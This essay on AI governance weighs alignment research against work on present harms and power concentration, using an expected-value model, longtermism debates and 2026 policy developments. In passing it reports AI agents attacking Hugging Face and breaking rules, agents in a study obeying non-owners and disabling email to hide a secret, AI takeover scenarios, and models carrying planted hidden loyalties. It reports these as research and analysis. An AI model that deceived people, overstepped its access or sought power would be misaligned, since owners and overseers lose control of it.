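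Most large companies later resisted rules about future risks too. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. OpenAI asked California to exempt companies from state rules if they already met federal or European ones. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. This opposition suggests that these people did not think frontier laws served their interests. But by September 2026 Altman was urging a slowdown again, which suggests that a company's position at any one time is poor evidence of a long-term plan.

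Anthropic is the exception. It endorsed SB 53, its chief executive opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, and in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards. Sacks's theory fits this record better than it fits OpenAI's. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the law burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals and leaves start-ups mostly alone. A company trying to keep out small competitors would want a law that burdened start-ups more. Anthropic may still have gained an advantage over its large rivals, because it already published much of what the law requires.

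The lobbying therefore supports the simpler view that companies usually oppose rules that would cost them money, whatever harm the rules are meant to prevent. It gives little support to the idea that companies invented or encouraged the fear of catastrophe to escape regulation.

Donors may have more influence over the agenda than companies. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp give the example of a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2022 the programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that the foundation had access that most groups representing gig workers or migrants lack. But only one of the nine forums those senators held in 2023 was about alignment and doomsday. Others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright.

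Money's influence is easier to see in who has the expertise when something goes wrong. Coefficient Giving helped start and still funds Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Redwood's researchers were a sensible choice because they had spent years preparing for that kind of failure. But that preparation also meant they were bound to focus more on whether the agents deceived people or sought power than on who should pay for the damage or who had agreed to the risk.

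Some funders try to protect their independence. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving by default donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity, and that another funder, the Astralis Foundation, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. These rules address financial conflicts of interest, but they don't give people whom AI is already harming any say in which investigators donors fund to be ready for the next incident.

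## How to compare the two priorities

Even if spending on alignment never reduced work on present harm, a donor with a million dollars would still have to choose between them. A small model can show what the choice depends on. It's far too simple to base the decision on, but to use it, people have to state assumptions they usually leave vague.

Let *a* be the chance that humans keep control of AI, and *j* the chance that they then share power widely. If they keep control and share power, the future is worth 1. If they lose control, it is worth 0. If they keep control but a small group holds the power, it is worth *c*. The expected value of the future, meaning the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, is then

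V = a[j + (1 − j)c]

Alignment research aims to raise the probability *a*, and work on who holds power aims to raise the probability *j*. Each percentage point added to *a* is worth (*j* + (1 − *j*)*c*)/100, and each percentage point added to *j* is worth *a*(1 − *c*)/100.

Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and *j* is 0.3. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Value of a concentrated future (*c*) | Gain per unit of *a* | Gain per unit of *j* |
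|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| −0.5 | −0.05 | 1.2 |

If a concentrated future is nearly as good as a shared one, keeping control matters far more than sharing power. If it is only slightly better than losing control, sharing power matters more. If it is much worse than losing control, better alignment does a little harm, because people who keep control will usually create a concentrated future, which in this case is worse than the loss of control they avoided.

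With these values of *a* and *j*, the order changes at c = 1/3. In general it changes at

c = (a − j) / (1 + a − j)

so the threshold depends only on the gap between the two chances. If *a* and *j* are equal, the threshold is 0, and alignment comes first unless a concentrated future is worse than losing control. If *a* is 0.95 and *j* is 0.1, it rises to about 0.46. People who think loss of control is likely therefore have a good reason to put alignment first even if they expect an oligarchy to be grim. But two people who agree on both probabilities can still disagree about what to do first, because much turns on how bad a concentrated future is compared with losing control.

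### How bad a concentrated future would be

80,000 Hours lists some reasons to think *c* could be fairly high. AI could produce so much wealth that people without power would still live better than today's richest. Autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler whom nobody could remove would have less reason to repress them. Somebody might even take power reluctantly, to end a dangerous race. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments especially convincing, and its reasons for a low *c* are more concrete. The Khmer Rouge, who had unchecked power in Cambodia, murdered a quarter of the population in four years. People who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and a ruler who started with good intentions could drop them whenever they became inconvenient. A small group could also make its moral mistakes permanent, as if the Victorians had been able to fix their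 opinions for ever.

*C* could even be negative. Davidson (2025) leans towards the view in his title, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, though he calls the piece a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them far more closely. He adds that humans are more likely than AI systems to hurt others out of sadism or revenge.

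Davidson notes that the right comparison is between the people and AI systems that would take over, not average ones. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, and he thinks this selection for ruthlessness could be very strong. An AI system that seized power would be one whose training had failed to make it cooperative. Its values might have little in common with ours, but he thinks it might still care about good things.

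Davidson's argument about human rulers is stronger than his argument about AI. He based his argument about AI partly on how well the models of early 2025 behaved, and warned that later systems would learn mostly from automatically scored tasks, which reward success more than kindness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were working on tasks of that kind, and earlier training had reinforced some of their rule-breaking. His comparison also concerns a deliberate seizure of power, but power could instead become concentrated through ordinary markets, and the people who ended up with it might be no worse than today's executives.

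*c* is an average over very different futures. If a comfortable oligarchy is worth 0.8 and a tyranny −0.5, someone who thinks they are equally likely should use 0.15, because V is linear in *c*. Raising *a* is then worth about 0.41 per unit and raising *j* about 0.68, so this person has reason to prioritize work on concentrated power despite expecting a comfortable oligarchy half the time.

Moral disagreement also affects *c*. A dictatorship that kept everyone rich and safe forever would be worth almost 1 to someone who values political power only as protection from abuse, and much less to someone who thinks people are owed a say in how they are governed.

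The comparison also depends on whose interests count. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, most people alive today would prefer almost any oligarchy, so someone who cares only about people alive today should give *c* a high value. Someone who cares about the next million years might fear a permanent tyranny more than a world run by AI systems with tolerable values. So, contrary to the usual assumption, concern for the present can favour alignment work, and concern for the distant future can favour work on who holds power.

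### What a percentage point costs

The table compares a percentage point of *a* with a percentage point of *j* as if both took the same resources to gain. If they don't, the gain from each has to be divided by the resources it takes. When *c* is 0.8, a point of *a* is worth about 5.4 times as much as a point of *j*, so work on power is the better choice only if a point of *j* takes less than a fifth of the resources. When *c* is 0.2, alignment is the better choice if a point of *a* takes less than about two-thirds of the resources that a point of *j* does.

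Nobody has measured these costs. People who compare causes often look at *neglectedness* instead, meaning how little work a problem already gets. The first people to work on a problem can usually do the easiest and most valuable parts, so an extra person achieves less as the field grows.

Extreme power concentration looks very neglected. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to reduce the risk that AI would lead to it, and even fewer working on it full time. In September 2025 it knew of one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI safety that year.

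Suppose that each doubling of spending buys the same progress and that the two problems are equally hard. The progress from an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to current spending, so the dollar would change *j* about 88 times as much as it would change *a*. Even if *c* is 0.8, work on power would be about 16 times as valuable per dollar.

This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as work on power. Governments, courts, universities and campaign groups do a great deal to prevent milder concentrations of power. Adding the $100 million a year that the Humanity AI foundations would spend on average reduces the ratio from 88 to about 3.4, which puts alignment ahead again when *c* is 0.8. Not all of that money concerns who holds power, so the best ratio is probably between 3.4 and 88.

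The problems may not be equally hard either. If one developer pulls far ahead, laws and campaigns might make little difference. 80,000 Hours also warns that badly planned work could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble for power. Stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind and leave direct work to those well placed to do it. That is sensible advice, but it means the field's small size is a weaker reason to join it than it first appears.

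### How much the future counts against relief now

Many critics of alignment research want relief for people AI harms today, which neither *a* nor *j* measures. Suppose a grant is certain to do one unit of good now, such as freeing some defendants whom a court kept in jail because of bad risk scores. If the future counts 10,000 times as much as this unit, the unit equals a rise in V of 0.0001. With *c* at 0.2, a rival grant could match it by raising *a* by 0.023 percentage points or *j* by 0.016.

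If the future counted only 100 times as much, the rival grant would have to raise *a* by 2.3 percentage points, which few grants could plausibly do. If it counted a billion times as much, almost any chance of improving it would make the rival grant the better choice. The weight depends on how many people will live and how long the effects of present choices will last, which are factual questions, and on how much those people's interests count, which is a moral question.

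Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that, in the decisions that matter most, the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. Examples of such decisions are how a society spends its money and how a graduate chooses a career. They define the far future as everything after about a century from now.

Greaves and MacAskill compare what $100 can do now with what it could do for the future. Insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives. The estimate for the future depends on how many people it might contain. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper gives a simple, cautious estimate of that number. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future people is 100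 trillion, or 10^14. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, because people might settle other planets or create conscious computer programs.

Most effects of our actions fade, so a large future would not matter much if we could not change it in lasting ways. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for *persistent states*, which last an extremely long time once the world enters them. Examples are extinction and rule by a superintelligent AI, whether the AI took power itself or a dictator handed it power to preserve his ideology.

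"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. Each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives if the future contains 10^14 people, or a trillion lives if it contains 10^24. Even the lower figure is 4,000 times what $100 spent on bednets achieves.

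The same assumptions lead to a very different result if we count only people alive today. A risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 would save 80,000 of eight billion people in expectation, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. But if the risk were 1 per cent instead of 0.1, the cost would fall to $1,250, well below that of bednets. Both figures assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone and would happen within the lifetimes of people alive today. People who think the danger is large and near can therefore favour alignment research over malaria prevention without counting future generations, but for those who think it is small or distant, the argument depends mostly on future people.

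Longtermism also does not clearly favor alignment over work on who holds power, because a permanent dictatorship is one of the two AI disasters that Greaves and MacAskill describe. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. A longtermist who accepted this would have to ask which constitutions, courts and forms of ownership would still work well in several centuries.

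The future carries much less weight if people's interests count for less the later they live. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, and with a constant population, the whole future counts for only about 100 times as much as the present year, however long it lasts. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount would defeat their argument, but almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. An exception is Lloyd (2021), who argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that nearness in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save people.

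The future also deserves less weight if nothing can be locked in. If the effect of a present choice has a 1 per cent chance of being undone each year, it will last 100 years on average. People who doubt that any dictator or AI system could preserve its aims for thousands of years should therefore give the future much less weight, even if they think a future person matters as much as a present one.

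### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill think one of the most likely weaknesses in their own case is that it may rest on tiny probabilities. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Many people feel it's at least permissible to save the thousand.

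A rule against such gambles is hard to write because accepting them and refusing them both have uncomfortable consequences. Suppose you hold a bet, and somebody repeatedly offers to exchange it for one with a slightly smaller chance of winning and a far bigger prize. If you accept every exchange, you end up with almost no chance of winning an enormous prize. To avoid that, you have to refuse at some point and hold that no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a minute drop in the odds.

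Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough to be a problem. People sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries about a one in a million risk of death, and spending the billion dollars on AI safety would give a chance of preventing the disaster ten times as large. This reply works well for a government but, as they acknowledge, less well for an individual, because someone who gives $10,000 has only a one in ten billion chance of preventing the disaster.

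Political action today has the same difficulty, since one person's vote or presence at a march almost never decides anything. Critics of concentrated power who want people to join movements therefore can't reject every small chance of a large benefit, but they can still object when the size of the benefit is a guess and nobody will ever find out whether the money helped.

### Not knowing what the long-run effects will be

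Almost everything people do has huge consequences that they can't foresee. A trip to the shops can delay a stranger, who then meets and has children with someone else, which changes who exists in every later generation. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out, because nobody has any reason to expect them to be better or worse if you go to the shops than if you stay at home.

A more serious worry is that people may be making a mistake they can't yet see. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would have known nothing of the scientific revolution and might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They reply that we can allow for possibilities we haven't thought of, and that we have to act on the evidence we have in any case. Funding research to make AI safe is surely more likely to make it safe than dangerous.

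That last claim is reasonable but not sufficient in the model. If *c* averages less than about −0.43, research that fully succeeds in keeping humans in control still makes the future worse. Alignment researchers can therefore be confident about their work's effect on *a* and still be wrong about its effect on V. The same is true of someone who breaks up a dominant AI company and so starts a race that nobody can stop.

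Greaves and MacAskill admit that they chose many of their probabilities with little objective guidance. They show how low their estimates would have to be for their argument to fail. With 10^14 future people, a 0.001 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.001 per cent chance that $1 billion would prevent it, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bednets would. They consider this combination unreasonable. It is pessimistic, but much of the gap between it and their own estimate comes from the assumed effect of the money, for which they have the least evidence.

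Other philosophers accept a limited form of longtermism. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) suggests that it holds for fewer decisions than many of its supporters believe. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. A few investments in the far future may be extremely valuable today even if most decisions don't depend on the far future and further investments are less valuable once people have made the best ones.

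Greaves and MacAskill called AI safety extremely neglected when the one major foundation working on it spent less than $30 million a year. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. If an extra dollar achieves only a thirtieth as much as it did then, their lower estimate falls from 100 lives per $100 to about three. That is still more than 100 times what bednets achieve, but it leaves less room for error in their other guesses.

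### Claims that do not trade against totals

Some critics reject the whole idea of adding up benefits and choosing the largest total. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of a book by MacAskill on how to do the most good with one's money, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan complained that the book said little about the causes of global inequality and used the word "oppression" only once. The philosopher Alice Crary makes what she calls the institutional critique in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021). She argues that effective altruism favours projects whose effects are easy to measure, and so neglects collective efforts to change the institutions that keep people poor. *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, calls this critique "the really decisive one".

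*The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) treats longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, which began with poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. But longtermists don't fund only what they can measure, since nobody can measure the chance of extinction. If they are willing to act on rough guesses about superintelligence, they have little excuse for dismissing a political movement because its effects are uncertain.

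The philosopher Jeff McMahan replied to this kind of criticism in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*. He had a higher opinion of the movement's critics in development economics, who recognised that they shared its ends and disagreed about priorities and means. Much of the institutional critique is also about means, and that part fits easily into the model. If political organising raises *j* more cheaply than research grants do, anyone who wants to raise V should fund organising.

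Other claims of justice don't fit the model. Suppose a county jailed a man because of a bad risk score, and $10,000 would compensate him. The same money spent on bednets would save two or three lives. Most people think the county should pay the man anyway, because it wronged him. This is a duty of repair, and the county can't meet it by doing more good for someone else.

The model also leaves out complicity, because it gives one unit of relief the same value whoever caused the harm. If a programmer refuses to improve software that an army uses to track people to their family homes and bomb them there, she may save nobody, because the army will find another programmer. But she may still be right to refuse, to avoid taking part in the harm.

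Such duties are usually treated as constraints. An agency with $100 million that owes $10 million in compensation should pay that first, then do as much good as possible with the other $90 million. If it gave the future a thousand times more weight, it would spend the $90 million differently but would still owe the $10 million.

However, a duty of repair binds particular people. A company that sold a discriminatory scoring program owes something to the people it harmed. A nurse in Norway who gives a tenth of her salary to charity probably doesn't, so the duty gives her no reason to choose audits over alignment research. Donors who made their fortunes in technology are harder to judge. If everyone who benefits from an unjust system is complicit in it, almost all the money in rich countries is owed to somebody, and repair takes up the whole budget. Critics who rely on a duty of repair therefore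 need to explain the limits of that duty.

### Whether high stakes override these claims

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even people who don't judge acts simply by the total good they do should accept strong longtermism. They say people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral constraint rules it out. They think choosing a charity or a career meets all three conditions. They allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes. They deny that their view would excuse using the guillotine to bring about liberal democracy, since France could have become democratic without the Terror.

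It is fair to put this argument to the Norwegian nurse but not to the county, because a serious constraint counts against the county spending the jailed man's compensation on AI safety. The argument therefore has almost no bearing on duties of repair, and mostly concerns money that nobody has a special claim to.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. He also draws on the *non-identity problem*. Large decisions about AI will change who meets whom and which children they have, so who is alive in the year 3000 will depend on what we choose. A bad choice will not leave any of those people worse off, because they would not have existed without it. If our strongest duties are to particular people, it's unclear to whom we would owe a better far future. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also abolish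 most of our duties to prevent climate change, which seems absurd. Their answer is persuasive, although it doesn't identify the mistake in the objection.

Another objection is that small benefits to many people don't add up to a claim as strong as one person's claim to escape great harm. Spending a billion dollars on AI safety might raise everyone's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, a tiny benefit to each, while a man in jail has a great deal to lose. Greaves and MacAskill reply that one British soldier in the Second World War made almost no difference to any particular person, yet he may well have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that such examples are weaker because nobody in them gives up a chance to save many identified people, which critics say longtermists do.

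Karri Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against such views directly rather than try to accommodate them. Bednets are an awkward case for these views, because each family that receives one also gets only a small reduction in risk. The objection supports helping identified victims, such as the jailed man, more than it supports giving to global health charities.

*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* offers longtermists a more modest reply. People can have excellent reasons to do something even when nobody could blame them for not doing it, and good people want to act well, not only to do their duty. This reply still matters, since most charity goes beyond duty, and it may be the most a longtermist can say to somebody who accepts the numbers but doesn't think we owe anything to people who may never exist.

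### What the model leaves out

The model treats *a* and *j* as separate, but work on one often changes the other. 80,000 Hours notes that people who fear that AI might turn on them are less likely to use it to seize power. Better alignment would remove that fear, which could lower *j*. With *c* at 0.2, alignment research would add nothing to V if it lowered *j* by about 0.7 percentage points for each point it added to *a*.

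The effect can also run the other way. A single developer with no competitors would face less pressure to cut corners on safety, so spreading power among many companies could lower *a*. But the competition to become that developer might be the most dangerous period. Some work avoids this conflict. For example, checking AI systems for hidden aims raises *a* if the aims are the system's own and *j* if an executive put them there. When *c* is 0.2, work that raises both by one percentage point is worth slightly more than the sum of the two gains in the table.

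Present injustice may also lower both chances. People whom courts and employers have treated unfairly have less reason to trust the institutions that would have to restrain AI companies, and an agency that can't correct a biased hiring program is unlikely to notice a hidden aim in a far more capable system. If the grant that was certain to do one unit of good also raised *a* and *j* by a hundredth of a percentage point each, V would rise by about 0.0001. With the future weighted at 10,000, this would double the grant's value.

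Nobody could detect an effect that small, so it's easy to believe in it when it suits one's argument. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that whatever is best for people now is also best for the distant future, since that would be a remarkable coincidence. Their doubt is justified, but it applies only to the *best* present projects. Some work on present harm, such as giving people a right to challenge automated decisions, could still do a good deal for the future too.

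The model also assumes that a future with shared power is a good one. A majority of voters can mistreat a minority, and rich democracies can share power among their own citizens while ignoring everyone else. People who have lost out in democratic decisions may not agree that such a future is worth 1. They could reasonably ask for a different measure, such as how the worst-off group fares, before accepting any of these calculations.

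## What each side would have people do

Most people will choose between these priorities through practical decisions, such as which experiment a researcher runs or how a legislator votes on a bill. Neither side has a single agreed programme, but each side's claims lead to fairly definite advice.

| | If alignment comes first | If present harm and power come first |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Start studying why agents break their limits in training. Stop work that mainly makes products more capable. Refuse to approve a model without seeing how the company trained it. | Start testing deployed systems with the people they affect. Stop calling a system aligned because it satisfies its buyer. Refuse to improve targeting or surveillance. |
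| Funder | Start paying for outside evaluators. Stop funding projects that mostly speed AI up. Refuse to let a company veto results. | Start funding unions, lawsuits and local campaigns. Stop paying public services to adopt AI for its own sake. Refuse money from companies that grantees may have to criticise. |
| Company employee | Start recording and reporting warning signs. Stop treating a passed test as proof of safety. Refuse to let AI systems build their successors unsupervised. | Start organising with colleagues, including the contractors who label data. Stop accepting ethics statements in place of a vote. Refuse contracts that would help a customer abuse people. |
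| Legislator | Start requiring tests, with a power to block releases. Stop relying on promises. Refuse to replace state laws with a weaker national one. | Start banning the most harmful uses and breaking up dominant firms. Stop giving data centres tax exemptions. Refuse to let companies assess themselves. |

Much of the critics' advice comes from the AI Now Institute. It calls its advice to legislators a "zero trust" agenda, because it thinks no rule should depend on a company's goodwill. It considers worker organising the clearest way to resist the AI companies, and wants unions to influence how employers use AI, then use their strength to redirect the whole technology industry. If automation makes strikes less effective, unions can bargain for more now than later, so organising is urgent even for somebody who cares mainly about the world after advanced AI.

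On the other side, the best-known programme for legislators is *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Amodei, the head of an AI company. He compares advanced models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only over those four risks, so a model that helped a government track its critics could pass. Amodei proposes separate remedies for job losses and abuses of state power.

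People who put alignment first disagree about whether to work for an AI company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends doing so as part of a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that people who want a job will say whatever their employer wants to hear. He also points out that Anthropic still has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race on safety. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

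The two programmes agree almost completely on when Congress should override state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress should do so only with a national law at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and should leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. Most of the company's critics would support that position.

### Measures that serve both aims

**Auditors** can look for hidden aims, whoever put them there. To check whether a model favours insiders, an auditor could show it pairs of contract bids that differ only in that one comes from the model's developer, and count how often it prefers that one. A fair model should do so about half the time. With 1,000 pairs, the typical chance error is 1.6 percentage points, so a model that chose its developer 52 per cent of the time could easily pass. With 10,000 pairs, the error falls to 0.5 points and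 the bias would stand out. But if the favouritism appeared only after a secret phrase, testing more pairs would not reveal it. The auditor would have to examine the training data and the records of who had changed the model.

This is a good reason to have *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with the access of an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Zvi says neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Illinois law requires safety audits, and California passed laws this autumn to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A safety audit need not include a search for favouritism, so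 legislators who want one should require it explicitly.

**Protection for whistleblowers** also works against both dangers. An executive who plants a secret loyalty in an AI system needs colleagues to keep quiet, and so does a company that ignores signs of losing control. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It doesn't protect a contractor abroad who labels data. The EU's protection is broader, and since August 2026 it has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including its ban on social scoring. All such laws will matter less as companies replace potential whistleblowers with AI.

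**Disclosure of the rules given to models** lets outsiders look for loopholes. 80,000 Hours recommends that people look for interpretations of these rules under which a model would help somebody seize power. Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a similar document. SB 53 separately requires safety plans, but a company can treat even these as a formality. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for the law and kept another policy that it takes more seriously.

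**Liability** gives companies a reason to prevent both biased rejections and runaway agents, but courts have to decide who pays. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead AI agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. One disabled its email program to protect a secret but didn't check that the secret was gone. The person who gave the order, the owner who granted the access and the company that built the model could each blame the other two.

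California no longer lets defendants argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. But the rules don't cover discrimination, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Liability is also a weak safeguard against the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage. Amodei wants liability alongside regulation, and says that obeying the regulations should not protect a careless company from lawsuits.

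**Limits on state use of AI** have made the least progress. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. This would make them harder for a president to use in a coup and easier to stop if they malfunctioned. But the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses. In the United States, some of the most important limits have depended on contracts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed. 80,000 Hours suggests designing those contracts so that neither the company nor the government gains too much influence. That would help only if someone outside both could read the contracts.

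### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to advanced models for a month before releasing them. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. This access could help the government prepare for new methods of attack. It also gives officials a month with capabilities the public lacks, a drawback for anyone who fears the state as much as the companies.

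On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promised four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models, particularly for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
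- a team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist.

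This is a useful start for people who put alignment first, because the companies have accepted in principle that outsiders should check their work. Critics of concentrated power get much less from it, because all four layers report to the company's own board and none requires a company to find out whom its models harm. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes many of the same principles. A "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February.

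### Open models and the number of developers

Once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. This appeals to critics of concentrated power because no company can then cut users off or secretly change the model's instructions. Chinese developers already give away models that can run on personal computers, according to *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security. But anyone can also remove an open model's safeguards, and if the model could help design a biological weapon, a single malicious user would be enough to make its release dangerous.

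The best reply is that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it gives people help they can't already get. By that test, developers could safely publish most models and hold back a few. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. The public would not get the strongest models, but no company would be far more capable than everyone supervising it.

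How many AI developers there should be depends on the kind of danger. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that the others can't prevent. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent, so a single developer would be much safer. But if the danger is that one developer seizes power, the other four may be able to stop it, so having more developers could be safer.

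The economist Kaushik Basu makes the second argument by comparison with nuclear weapons. The only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and restraint came after others had the bomb. But this is a single case from the last weeks of a world war, and a few more nuclear powers could have made an accident more likely even while they deterred one another.

A single project run by several governments might combine the advantages. If five partners all had to approve any dangerous step, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing, the chance of all five wrongly agreeing would be 0.1^5, or 0.001 per cent. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a crisis could frighten all five into the same mistake. The project would also have no outside competitor to expose it, and excluded countries would have little reason to trust it. 80,000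 Hours proposes building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would spread some control without merging the developers.

Laws can also affect the number of developers unintentionally. California's and New York's laws on frontier risk are meant to go easier on small developers, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that the revenue thresholds spare them the burden.

### Monitoring computing power

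Governments could detect secret AI projects by tracking chips. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations and a chip usefully performs 4 × 10^14 a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 29 days, but a group with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small groups and monitor those with the most chips. Some proposals for an international agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and tracks chips to verify the cap.

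Inspecting data centres and requiring permission to train models would help guard against loss of control and against a company or government secretly pulling ahead. But the authorities would also learn who was training what, and a government could refuse permission to its opponents. Limiting inspections to the largest data centres and allowing appeals to a court would answer much of this objection. Progress in training methods is a harder problem. If developers learned to build the same model with a tenth of the computing, a group with 1,000 chips could do it in under ten months, and the inspectors would have to watch many more people.

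Some rules of this kind exist. Developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei supports three more American bills on chips, partly to address the fear that China would overtake a country that slowed down.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines *pacing* as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability appear, in one country or worldwide. An open letter in July had called for government support of an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

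He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying alignment in the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers now have plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also warns that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet.

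In November he called for legislation that included speed limits, to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might continue developing AI. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone, including China. That's a good question because a treaty could remove the objection about China, but a pause would still delay AI's benefits, which is his other objection.

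Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. China's Global Times made a similar charge against the United States as a whole, claiming that the plan would preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

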